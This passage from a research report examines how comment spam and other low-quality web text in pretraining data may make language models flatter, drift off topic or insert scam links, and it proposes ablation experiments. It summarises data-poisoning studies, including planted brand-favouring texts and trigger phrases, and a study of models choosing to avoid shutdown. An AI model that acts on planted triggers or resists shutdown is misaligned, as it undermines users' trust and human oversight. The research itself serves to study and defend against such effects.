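No one appears to have published a count of how often base models turn to advertising when they continue a web page. The sycophancy tests do show that these models readily drift from the task. Yang and colleagues had to discard replies in which a model made up further questions, which happened especially with base models. A base model continues a document, and a document with one exam question often has another after it. In Yao and colleagues' tests, one base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn of the conversation.

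Other parts of a web page besides the comments can also teach a model to change the subject. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a Chinese news page in mC4, a public training dataset. Most of the page is ordinary news, but its beginning and end contain spam, including one gambling phrase that appears 67 times. A model trained on such pages could learn to move from news to gambling at the end of an article, even if the pages had no comments. Menus, "related posts" and advertisements inside an article could teach similar shifts.

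Another possible cause of topic shifts is packing. Developers usually train on fixed-length sequences made by joining several documents, with a special marker between them. A recipe might be followed by a page about car insurance. If a base model finishes the recipe, writes the marker and begins something about insurance, it has started a new document. The software should stop sampling at the marker, but this won't help if the model starts a new document without writing the marker.

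Suppose 5% of continuations start an unrelated document without a marker, and 2.2% of those documents are advertisements, the share of "Spam / Ads" in the cleaned web corpus described earlier. That would produce about 11 advertisements in 10,000 continuations even if comment spam had no effect on the model. A count of all topic shifts would be inflated far more, since it would also include the other 489 new documents.

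Several additions to the proposed test could separate these causes:

- **A different heading.** Replace the reply form with "Related posts" for some prompts. If both headings lead to equally many promotions, the model is probably responding to the end of the article or to page furniture in general.
- **An unfinished article.** Cut some articles off in the middle of a paragraph. Comment spam should be rare there, while a model that drifts from any subject may do so anyway.
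- **The form of the shift.** Note whether the promotion follows praise or a commenter's name. An advertisement that opens like a new web page is more likely to come from packing.

### Scam addresses in generated code

Web addresses are easier to check than flattery because software can extract them and look them up. In November 2024, someone asked ChatGPT for a program to buy cryptocurrency, ran it, and lost about $2,500. The program had sent their wallet's private key to a scam site. Scammers had posted documentation for their fake service on GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and elsewhere.

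Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025), in *Scam2Prompt*, measured how often this happens. They found 28,570 still-readable pages on sites listed in scam databases, and used language models to turn the content into about 265,000 programming requests. Four production models then wrote the programs, and on average 4.24% of these contained an address that at least one of three security services flagged as malicious.

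Every request came from a scam page, so this isn't the rate for ordinary programmers. The researchers also selected 1,377 requests for which all four models had produced malicious addresses, and gave them to seven newer models. Between 12.9% and 47.3% of these requests led to malicious code. These rates are higher partly because the researchers chose the hardest cases for the set, which they describe as a stress test.

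A scam address in the output can have three origins:

- **Copied:** the address was in the request.
- **Memorized:** it was in the training text.
- **Invented:** the model composed something plausible.

Copying matters more than you would think from the overall figure. Of the 3,150 requests that led all four original models to produce malicious code, 1,991 named a scam address or domain. But copying can't explain every case, because the newer models still produced malicious code for between 13.8% and 48.8% of the 1,035 stress-test requests that named no scam site.

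Memorization is a likely explanation for many of those cases. The four original models, trained by three different companies, all produced addresses from the same 2,029 malicious domains. Some of this overlap probably comes from requests that named the domain. Chen and colleagues also found scam sites missing from the databases they had started with, and the maintainers of one database later confirmed 62 of them. Having these sites in their training data would help explain how the models produced the addresses.

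The models agreed much less on full addresses. Only 1,119 were common to all four, while GPT-4o produced 4,713 that no other model did. A model may memorize a domain and then invent the rest of the address. The security checks can't properly measure how often models invent addresses, because they would usually pass an unregistered, made-up domain as harmless. It could become dangerous later if a scammer registered it.

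To separate the three origins, a researcher could first discard any address whose domain appears in the request, then search the training text for the remaining domains and full addresses. Finding the domain but not the full address would suggest a mixture of memory and invention. The search requires open training data, which wasn't available for the production models in the audit. Domain registration dates are a partial substitute, since a model can't have memorized a site created after the model's training ended.

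The audit shows that addresses from malicious pages can survive post-training and appear in an assistant's answers. It is weaker evidence about comment spam, because the programs needed an address to work, so the models gave a wrong address but did not insert an unrequested one. Scammers had also written much of this material for programmers, and it reappeared when someone asked a programming question. This looks like confinement, except that the cue is the subject of the request instead of a reply form.

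### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

GPT-4o's vocabulary gives some clues about its training data, which OpenAI doesn't publish. Before training a model, developers build its vocabulary with a program that selects which pieces of text become tokens. The program starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighboring tokens. A long phrase becomes one token only if it is common in the text used to build the vocabulary.

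Zhang and colleagues examined the Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that have more than two characters. Their panel of six experts classed 773 of them, or 46.6%, as polluted. Of these, 459 concerned online gambling and 219 concerned adult content. The older GPT-4's vocabulary had no polluted tokens. Some polluted tokens may not be spam, because the category includes phrases such as "free video" that can appear on legitimate sites.

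The researchers also estimated how much of this material GPT-4o's developers had collected. More frequent phrases tend to enter a vocabulary earlier, so a token's position roughly indicates its frequency. From the position of a Japanese adult-film actress's name, they estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training data. They then added such pages to an open dataset in that proportion and built a new vocabulary. The name was at position 181,497, close to its position of 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary.

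This makes the estimate plausible, but only OpenAI could confirm it. On mC4, where the researchers could check their method, it estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, while the true figure was 2.14%. The pages could have come from anywhere on the web, so the vocabulary is evidence of exposure to web spam in general, not comment spam in particular.

GPT-4o may not have trained on much of the spam, since developers can build a vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on a cleaner one. The model correctly repeated only 54.2% of the polluted tokens, compared with 96.0% of normal tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the spam was present in pretraining but missing from later training. The same failures could occur if developers had removed most of the spam before pretraining, leaving few examples of those tokens to learn from. In either case, failing to repeat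 a gambling phrase is a different problem from inserting one into a conversation.

### Tracing outputs with OLMoTrace

When the training text is public, researchers can search it for the words a model writes. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for several OLMo models. For the largest, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens from pretraining, mid-training and post-training, and it takes about 4.5 seconds for an average reply. It works in five steps:

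1. It finds the longest passages in the reply that occur word for word in the training text. A passage cannot continue past a period or line break.
2. It keeps the longest and most unusual passages, up to about 5% of the number of tokens in the reply. For a reply of 450 tokens, that is 23 passages.
3. It retrieves up to 10 training documents for each passage.
4. It merges passages that overlap and excerpts from the same document.
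5. It ranks the documents by how closely they match the subject of the whole conversation.

The search is fast because an index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it, so finding a passage is like looking up a word in a dictionary.

OLMoTrace is better at finding links than praise because its second step favors unusual passages. It measures how unusual a passage is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. If "Great", "post" and "!" each make up one token in 1,000, the product is one in a billion. A passage of ten equally common tokens would score one in 10³⁰, so it would rank higher. "Great post!" would usually be missing from the results, while a spammer's web address would probably remain. For short phrases, researchers can use infini-gram, the search engine behind OLMoTrace, which counts how often any phrase occurs.

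A match proves only that the same words are in the training text. Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that the matching documents caused the output. Thousands of pages may contain the same compliment, and a model could produce it without having seen any of them. A match is more informative for an odd web address, which a model is unlikely to produce by chance. Even then, the address may occur both in spam comments and on the advertised site, so someone has to read the matching pages.

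The absence of a match proves little, because changing one word splits a matching passage in two. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this in code in which researchers had renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but it was much worse than a competing method at ranking the true source first for passages longer than 15 tokens. Spam templates vary their words in much the same way. A model could learn the pattern from 1,000 versions of example A and write another version that matches none of them for more than a few words.

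Tracing would be most useful in the proposed test if researchers also traced ordinary continuations. Suppose 60 of 100 spam-like continuations contain passages found in comment threads. This would mean little if 55 of 100 ordinary ones did too. A large difference would suggest that the model may have learned the wording from comment threads, but researchers would have to train another model without those comments to find out whether it would still write spam-like continuations.

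## Running a training experiment that isolates comment spam

An ablation experiment trains matched models that differ in only one ingredient. No one appears to have published an ablation that removes only comment spam and counts empty praise, topic shifts and inserted links. The design below is therefore a proposal, though parts of it come from experiments on planted comments, junk social media posts and other low-grade text.

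### Four versions of the same text

Researchers would start with a filtered collection of web pages and label every comment on them as spam or genuine. They would then make four versions of the collection:

- **All text** keeps everything.
- **No spam** loses the spam comments but keeps the articles and the genuine comments.
- **No comments** loses every comment.
- **Random removal** loses as many tokens as the no-spam version, but from random places. These tokens should come out in passages about as long as a comment, because deleting scattered words would leave broken sentences.

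| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| No spam and random removal | The effect of the spam itself |
| All text and random removal | The effect of swapping that much text of any kind |
| No comments and no spam | The effect of genuine comments |
| All text and no comments | The effect of leaving out comments altogether |

Suppose the all-text and random-removal models each insert a link in 1.0% of their outputs, the no-spam model in 0.5%, and the no-comments model in 0.4%. Spam would then account for about half of the links and genuine comments for very few. If the no-spam model stayed at 1.0% and only the no-comments model dropped to 0.5%, genuine comments would account for about half of the links instead, perhaps because readers recommended their own blogs.

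The researchers should delete comments only after the quality filters have run. If they deleted them earlier, some pages would pass filters that they would have failed with their comments included, and the versions of the training data would contain different articles.

Researchers should also delete only the comments, not the pages that carry them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that, for other unwanted material, removing individual tokens caught as much of it as removing whole documents did, while discarding less of everything else. If researchers deleted our bread recipe along with the garden-furniture advertisement below it, they would also be measuring the effect of losing recipes.

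### Matching token counts and seeds

If 0.3% of a 52-billion-token collection is comment spam, the no-spam model would train on 156 million fewer tokens than the all-text model. This difference probably wouldn't matter much, but the effect of the spam may be small too. Researchers can fill the gap with fresh pages from the same crawl, cleaned the same way.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) replaced much more text. To test whether reading about AI affects how a model behaves, they trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without such text. Their blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which they replaced by resampling from the rest. Both models trained on 500 billion tokens, but the filtered model saw only 453.5 billion unique tokens, so repetition could have caused some of the difference between the models. Replacing the flagged documents with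 new pages would avoid this.

Two models can also differ by chance. A seed is a number that sets the random choices in training, such as the model's starting parameters and the order of the text. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, even when only the starting parameters changed. Results vary less in some other setups. In *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), five runs of the same recipe had standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.55 percentage points on six benchmarks.

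These figures are for benchmark accuracy, and nobody seems to have measured how much link insertion varies between seeds. But a half-point difference would be as large as the effect in the example above. Researchers should therefore start all four versions from the same seed, keep their shared text in the same order, and then repeat the whole set with new seeds.

### How many outputs to collect

Link insertion is probably rare, so the test needs a lot of outputs. To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, the number needed from each model is about

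n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. For rates of 1.0% and 0.5%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) / 0.000025 ≈ 4,700.

With 4,700 outputs per model, researchers would expect about 47 links from one model and 23 or 24 from the other. Telling a link rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1% would take about 23,500 outputs per model. Empty praise may be more common and so easier to study. Telling a rate of 10% from one of 5% would take only about 430 outputs per model.

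Outputs from the same prompt aren't fully independent, so the experiment needs more of them. With m outputs per prompt and a correlation of r between them, the total number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. If r is 0.05, drawing 50 outputs from each prompt would raise the total from 4,700 to about 16,000, while drawing five would raise it to only about 5,600. It is therefore better to use more prompts with fewer outputs each.

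More outputs can't make up for too few training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed, and found that the variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that error bars usually show. If that also held for link insertion in pretrained models, one run per version with 4,700 outputs would have only about 37% power, and even unlimited outputs would raise it to only about 50%. Three runs per version would bring it back to 80%. A few more would be safer, since researchers would also have to estimate the variation between runs from those same runs.

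### Why benchmark scores aren't enough

Most benchmarks check whether a model gets the right answer. If a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly and then recommended a garden-furniture shop, software that checks only the chosen letter would still give it full marks.

Tice and colleagues' results show that removing text from the training data can change a model's behavior with little effect on its benchmark scores, so benchmarks alone can be misleading. They asked their models to choose between two actions in scenarios about AI, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. On questions drawn from articles, the base model trained on all the text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the one trained without text about AI. After post-training, the two models averaged 0.49 and 0.48 on seven ordinary benchmarks.

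Comment spam may not have as large an effect, because the text about AI made up a much larger share of the collection and the questions closely matched its subject. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, because each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor.

### Larger doses and cheaper runs

The natural amount of comment spam may have an effect too small to detect. A dose series would add models trained with more spam, for example 1% and 3% of tokens, while keeping the total number of tokens constant. The extra spam should be different comments from elsewhere in the crawl and appear under articles. Repeating the same few comments would mostly test memorization.

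This experiment is practical with small models. Graf and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters in about nine hours on four H100 nodes. If each node had eight processors, as is common, that is roughly 290 processor-hours. Training the four versions with three seeds each would take about 3,500 processor-hours, and each additional dose would add about 860.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (*Train Once, Answer All*, 2025) reduced the compute needed by running ten experiments in a single training run. They retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, changing 1.8% of the text, and used the original model as a baseline. The changes included facts about invented people and things, leaked benchmark answers, and phrases meant to trigger bad behavior. On 10,000 questions unrelated to the changes, the two models scored 55.15% and 55.51%.

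Researchers might plant spam comments for fictional businesses, with 100 for a furniture shop, 1,000 for a watch shop and 10,000 for a casino, then count how often the model brings up each one. A single training run would show how the effect on web addresses changes with the number of comments. This wouldn't work for empty praise, because the same model would learn from the praise in all three sets combined.

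Bordt and Pawelczyk also devised a test for such interactions. They took a partly trained model, continued its training with about 1% of the text replaced by material from one experiment, and measured the outcomes of all the others. Their experiments didn't noticeably affect each other, but training on the answers to one science benchmark raised accuracy on a harder one by 6.2 points. They advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviors, as experiments on the three invented shops would.

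Researchers could also add spam only near the end of training, starting from an existing checkpoint. This takes even less compute but may exaggerate the effect, since old comment spam is presumably mixed into ordinary training data from the start. In Tice and colleagues' base models, synthetic text about AI changed behavior more when it came late in training than when it was spread throughout.

Researchers should then give each model the same post-training, using data without planted spam, and run the behavioral tests before and after. The three closest published experiments suggest that the results could change a lot between the two.

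### Planted comments that favor a brand

After tracing comments through filters, Graf and colleagues tested how planted comments affect a model. They wrote texts favoring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna, citing reasons such as reliability or cost. For each pair of companies, they used 40 texts in training and kept 20 for testing. They trained models of five sizes on web text from Dolma 3, with about 40 tokens per parameter. The planted texts made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

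For the test, they swapped the company names in each favorable answer and compared the probabilities of the two versions. A model with no preference would favor the promoted company about 50% of the time. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model favored the promoted company than a model of the same size trained without planted texts.

| Model size (parameters) | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
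|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

In the largest base model, preference for the promoted company rose from 52.5% to 63.7% at the lowest dose and 71.5% at the highest. Instruction tuning on chat and safety examples reduced the effect to between 2.3 and 3.3 percentage points.

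Even those few points are uncertain. Each score averages only 60 test texts, 20 for each pair of companies, and in the two largest tuned models a higher dose didn't consistently produce a larger effect. The table also covers only texts laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Texts without speaker labels, which look more like ordinary comments, raised the largest base model's preference by 18.2 points at the highest dose, but after tuning the difference was −0.3 points.

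Even the smallest dose was highly repetitive. At 40 tokens per parameter, the largest model trained on 52 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 520,000. The example texts average 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 520,000 tokens is enough for 10,400 texts, or 260 copies of each of the 40 texts. At 0.1%, each text would have appeared about 26,000 times.

The number of copies of each text in the training data may explain most of the apparent difference between model sizes. At a dose of 0.001%, the effect grew from 3.0 points in the smallest base model to 11.2 in the largest. But the smallest model trained on only 2.6 billion tokens, which included about 13 copies of each text at that dose. At 0.01%, it trained on about 130 copies, and the effect was 9.5 points. That is close to the 11.1 points for the 709-million-parameter model, which trained on about 140 copies at the lowest dose. A dose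 series should therefore report copies as well as percentages.

Graf and colleagues scored likelihoods rather than free text. A model can prefer Citroën when scored on two prepared answers and still never mention cars in a conversation about bread. The experiment shows that planted comments can shift a base model's preferences, but it doesn't measure topic shifts or link insertion.

Natural comment spam is also less focused. It was roughly estimated earlier to make up 0.14% to 0.36% of filtered text, which is more than the highest dose here, but it advertises so many different products that any one shop would usually have a tiny share. Much of the spam contains empty praise, so a model seems more likely to learn general flattery than a preference for a particular shop.

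### Junk posts from social media

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued training four finished assistants on posts from Twitter, now X. In their main test, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such engagement. Each set contained about 1.22 million tokens. All the models then received the same brief instruction tuning.

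For one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, the researchers also mixed the two sets in different proportions. The first row shows its accuracy on difficult grade-school science questions when it reasoned step by step, and the second shows its score on tasks involving long texts.

| Test | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
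| Long texts | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

The original model, after the same instruction tuning, scored 77.2 on the science questions, so training on the control posts alone lowered the score by about five points. Without a control group, the researchers would have attributed that drop to the junk too.

The damage was hard to repair. Further instruction tuning, on 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk data, still left the model 17.3 points below the original on the science questions. Most of its failures there happened because it skipped steps in its reasoning.

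These results apply only partly to comment spam. The models trained on concentrated junk after the rest of their training, while comment spam is probably less than 1% of pretraining text. Replacing 20% of the control posts with junk lowered the science score by less than a point. The tests covered reasoning, long texts, safety and personality, but not flattery or links.

The junk posts also differed from the control posts in length and popularity. When Xing and colleagues separated the two, choosing posts by length alone lowered scores on the science questions by 10.0 points, and choosing them by popularity alone lowered scores by 16.6. Comment spam is often short, but it rarely has likes or reposts. Short spam might still teach a model to give shorter answers, which is another reason to match passage lengths in the random-removal version and to record the length of the models' outputs.

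The dose results suggest that effects measured at one dose can't be reliably extrapolated to another. Most of the loss on science questions came after junk exceeded half of the mixture. In Graf and colleagues' largest base model, by contrast, the lowest dose already produced more than half of the maximum effect, and increasing the dose from 0.01% to 0.1% added only 0.3 points. If 3% comment spam made a model insert links in 3% of its outputs, it wouldn't follow that 0.3% spam produces links in 0.3% of them.

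### Toxic text from a forum

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models from scratch, which is closer to the proposed design. They kept the amount of text from C4, a cleaned web dataset, constant and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive discussion, so that the posts made up 0% to 25% of the mixture in steps of five points. At each percentage, they trained two models of about a billion parameters with different seeds.

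The table compares models whose training data contained no 4chan text with models whose training data contained 10%. The scores measure how toxic the models' continuations of Real Toxicity Prompts were. These prompts are sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic text.

| Treatment | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Instructions to be respectful | 31.00 | 24.84 |
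| Weak steering | 24.83 | 20.09 |
| Preference training | 29.67 | 13.02 |

Training on 4chan text made the base model much more toxic, but it became less toxic than the clean model after any of these treatments, including steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations as it generates text. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more toxic examples represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes the toxicity easier to suppress. Before treatment, the two models' losses on ordinary web text were 2.60 and 2.62, so comparing losses would have revealed little of the change in behavior.

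Tice and colleagues found a similar reversal. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI systems, equal to about 1% of the training text, raised their base model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on questions drawn from articles. After post-training, that model made fewer such choices than the one trained without the extra documents.

Comment spam could work the same way, which would make flattery harder to remove from a model trained without it. But the smallest nonzero share of 4chan text tested was 5%, at least 14 times the estimated share of comment spam. Developers also deliberately train models not to be toxic, whereas preference training can reward flattery. If spam gave a model a clearer representation of empty praise, that might help a developer remove such praise, but it could have no effect or increase flattery if the training rewarded praise.

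### Results from models that are too small

Small models take less compute to train, but their results may not hold for larger models. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on 670 million tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl text and on five filtered versions of it. A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on most filtered versions, and it seemed unlikely to catch up. After enough passes through the unfiltered text, models with at least 330 million parameters did better than those trained on any filtered version.

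They also added documents with the words in random order, which hurt the smallest model. After enough training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with these documents than without them, except at the largest amount, which was eight times the size of the original collection. Someone who tested only the smallest model would have reported that these documents were harmful.

Mohri and colleagues propose that a large enough model can process junk separately from useful text, which fits the confinement hypothesis. But their study measured loss and benchmark scores, mostly for what this report calls base models, and included no post-training or tests of flattery.

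However, the advantage from shuffled documents disappeared when the researchers measured only a document's first token, where a model cannot tell whether the words will be in order. The end of an article may pose a similar problem if the extractor has removed the reply form.

Small models may also fail to show effects that appear in larger ones. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, the effects of planted text generally grew with model size, and only models with at least 546 million parameters could solve planted math problems. A comment-spam ablation should therefore use at least three model sizes. If the effect shrinks steadily as models grow, it may not matter for the largest ones.

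### Removing the wrong text

The no-spam version depends on a detector that can tell spam from sincere praise. Suppose a collection has 300 spam comments, half of which contain empty praise, and 700 genuine comments, 210 of which thank the author. A detector that removes 90% of the spam and 30% of the thank-you notes would take out 135 flattering spam comments and 63 sincere ones, so almost a third of the praise it removed would be genuine. If the resulting model flattered users less, the researchers couldn't be sure that removing the spam was the reason.

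They could check this with a fifth version that keeps the spam and removes only sincere praise. They should also read a random sample of what the detector deleted. A verdict on the whole page wouldn't be enough. *ReScraper* (2026), for example, uses a language model to judge the text that web-cleaning software keeps. The instructions are to remove spam and keep informative text, including discussions, but the model gives only one verdict per page.

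If a cautious detector instead misses half the spam, the difference between the models may shrink by about half. The researchers would then have to distinguish 1.0% from 0.75% rather than from 0.5%, which takes about 21,800 outputs per model instead of 4,700.

Removing every comment changes the form of the training text as well as its content. *Dolma* tests three ways to present Reddit discussions. Models did better on later tasks when each post and comment was a separate document than when documents contained partial or full threads. *Dolma* suggests that threads may bring in short, repeated comments. The no-comments model could therefore differ from the no-spam model because it was never trained on several people's remarks in a row, whatever those remarks said.

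Deletion can also change the mix of topics. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) classified web pages by subject, quality and toxicity. Pages about sensitive subjects such as war and protests often scored as toxic, but many were well-written news articles, so a filter meant to remove abuse could also remove good reporting.

A spam detector could make a similar mistake with genuine comments about medicines, loans or gambling, because spammers often advertise those things. To control for this, researchers could label the pages by topic and format, then match the deletions in the random-removal version to those in the no-spam version by topic and format. If 8% of the tokens the detector deleted came from health blogs, 8% of the randomly deleted tokens should too.

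## Choosing whether to delete, clean, label or rewrite comment threads

Every time developers build a training collection, they have to decide what to do with comment threads. They can delete every comment, clean pages line by line, label comments so that the model can tell them from articles, or have another model rewrite the pages. No one appears to have compared these options on comment spam, so developers have to rely on experiments on related text.

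### Deleting every comment

The simplest option is to drop comment sections while converting HTML to text, which takes one setting in Trafilatura. Graf and colleagues suggest this as a defense against planted comments, but they didn't test it.

Deleting all comments would remove little genuine text. By the rough estimate given earlier, comments make up about 0.68% of crawled text, and between 30% and 68% of their words are spam. Genuine comments therefore amount to between 0.2% and 0.5% of the text, or roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens per trillion. But some of them contain information the article lacks, such as a reader's warning that the loaf needs another ten minutes in the oven.

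Wettig and colleagues offer some evidence on whether such text is useful. They searched for the best mix of page formats for the benchmarks MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects, and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

1. They trained 512 small models, each on a different random mix of formats.
2. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers.
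3. They fitted a statistical model that predicts this result from the mix.
4. They searched for the mix with the best predicted result.

| Format | Natural share | Best mix for MMLU | Best mix for HellaSwag | Best mix for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 26.4% | 31.5% | 19.7% |
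| Spam or ads | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The mix for MMLU has no spam pages but keeps comment sections at about their natural share. This is only a mild argument against deleting all comments, because the search favored mixes close to the natural one, and a format that made no difference would also have stayed near its natural share. The HellaSwag mix cuts comment sections by almost half. The comment section category also includes forums, which may be more useful than the threads under blog posts. The small models had only 50 million parameters, so Wettig and colleagues warn that the predictions are sensitive to noise and may not hold for larger models.

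Wettig and colleagues then trained a larger model, with about 1.4 billion parameters, on the format mix for both benchmarks. It averaged 53.4 on nine benchmarks, compared with 51.6 for a model trained on the natural mix. But tutorials and academic writing each had about six times their natural share in the format mix, so the gain is weak evidence about comments.

Visitors' posts are the main content of a question-and-answer site, so a rule that deletes every container with "comment" in its name could remove useful replies. The best data mix for MMLU has three times the natural share of such pages. Developers who delete comments should therefore exempt forums, which they can find with format labels like those of Wettig and colleagues. Deletion also misses any thread that the extractor doesn't recognize.

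### Why selective filters need checking

A developer who wants to keep good comments needs a filter that picks out the bad ones, but filters can remove more of some people's text than of others'. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) studied filters meant to remove harmful text. They ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 100,000 English pages, and counted the mentions of well-known people that each filter removed.

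One widely used list of banned words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women but 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. The words it matched most often were about sex and pornography. All five filters for harmful text removed mentions of women at a higher rate overall, while the two quality filters removed mentions of men at a higher rate.

A spam filter could make the same kind of mistake with comments, though the study didn't cover them. A word list containing "loan", "pills" and "dating" would catch many advertisements, but also genuine comments from people in debt or taking medication.

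Developers shouldn't judge a filter by how much it removes. One of the quality filters kept 69.3% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, but only 55% of all sentences. A filter could likewise discard many comments and still keep most of the spam, so a developer has to test it on comments that people have labeled.

### Cleaning line by line

Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, cleaned part of FineWeb by deleting poor lines and keeping the rest of each page. Their method has four steps:

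1. **Label a sample.** GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, read 328,472 lines from 20,000 pages, in batches of up to 15 consecutive lines. It marked each line as clean or gave it a label describing the problem.
2. **Group the labels.** The model produced 547 labels for poor lines. The researchers treated the rarest as clean, checked samples of the others, and had another model sort the remaining 382 into broad categories.
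3. **Train a classifier.** DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model, learned to imitate the labels.
4. **Score everything.** The classifier gave every line in a 10-billion-token sample a score from 0 to 1. Dropping lines below 0.50 cut the sample by 8%, and dropping those below 0.90 cut it by 25%.

GPT-4o mini labeled 7,339 lines, or 2.23%, as promotional and spam content. This figure counts lines instead of words and includes advertising by the sites themselves, so it isn't an estimate of comment spam. Two people reviewed 726 of the labels, and their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.79 and 0.60. They could see the model's labels while judging them, which probably raised the agreement.

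Henriksson and colleagues then trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on the original sample and both cleaned versions, five times each. The models trained on cleaned text matched the best HellaSwag score of those trained on the original about 6,000 steps sooner, out of 18,994, or with about 32% less training. This figure excludes the computing needed to clean the text, though anyone can reuse the cleaned dataset.

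The size of the final gain is less clear. The paper reports a gain of 0.1 points and a final score of 0.31 for both cleaned versions. If those numbers were on the same scale, the original would have scored 0.21, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among HellaSwag's four answers. The true gain must be much smaller, perhaps a percentage point or less.

The gain is also hard to credit to removing spam. Promotional lines were only 16% of the lines labeled as poor, and the researchers removed all the categories together, including broken formatting, citations and legal notices. They left a comparison with random lines removed for future work. The models trained on cleaned text also had less text for the same number of training steps, so with the 25% cut they trained on about a third of it twice.

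The classifier may be poorly suited to comment spam in any case. Among the five top-scoring lines that Henriksson and colleagues list is this one, with a score of 0.9659:

> I'd love it if you'd visit and give me your impressions and/or suggestions.

A blogger might have written that sincerely, but it could also end example A, the garden-furniture comment. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases because it processes each line separately, whereas GPT-4o mini at least had access to the neighboring lines. Example B, the list of watch advertisements, would probably score much lower. Line-level cleaning may therefore have the same weakness as extraction rules, removing the ugliest spam but keeping friendly-sounding spam.

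### Editing with more context

A tool that reads the whole page could compare a comment with the article above it. In *UltraX*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model that reads long passages and writes a short list of edits. The model can keep or delete the whole text, delete a range of lines, replace words within a line, or add a line. Ordinary software then makes the changes, which takes much less computation than having the model write out the whole page again.

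On FineWeb, UltraX's edits removed 8.5% of the tokens. A model with about a billion parameters averaged 46.14 on ten benchmarks after training on the edited text, compared with 45.08 after training on the original. An older editing tool, ProX-C, removed 12.1% of the tokens, and the model trained on its output averaged 45.05. This comparison partly makes up for the missing random-removal test, because it suggests that the benefit depends on which text a tool removes, not just how much. UltraX also had the highest average on the four other collections that Zhao and colleagues tested.

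UltraX has no clear policy on comments. Its instructions tell the model to remove advertisements, menus, subscription prompts and "comment section headers", and to keep anything doubtful, but they don't mention the comments themselves. A separate prompt, used to prepare the FineWeb training examples, calls for deleting the notice "Comments are closed" and any page that is purely spam. About 45% of the line deletions on FineWeb were near the end of a page, where comments usually appear, but copyright notices and related links appear there too. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many comments the tool removed.

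Removing the header and keeping the comments could be worse than leaving both. Under the confinement hypothesis, a heading such as "12 comments" is one of the clearest cues for spam. Without it, "Great post!" directly follows the last step of the recipe. UltraX might also only partly clean example A, deleting the furniture advertisement but leaving the empty praise. No one seems to have tested either possibility.

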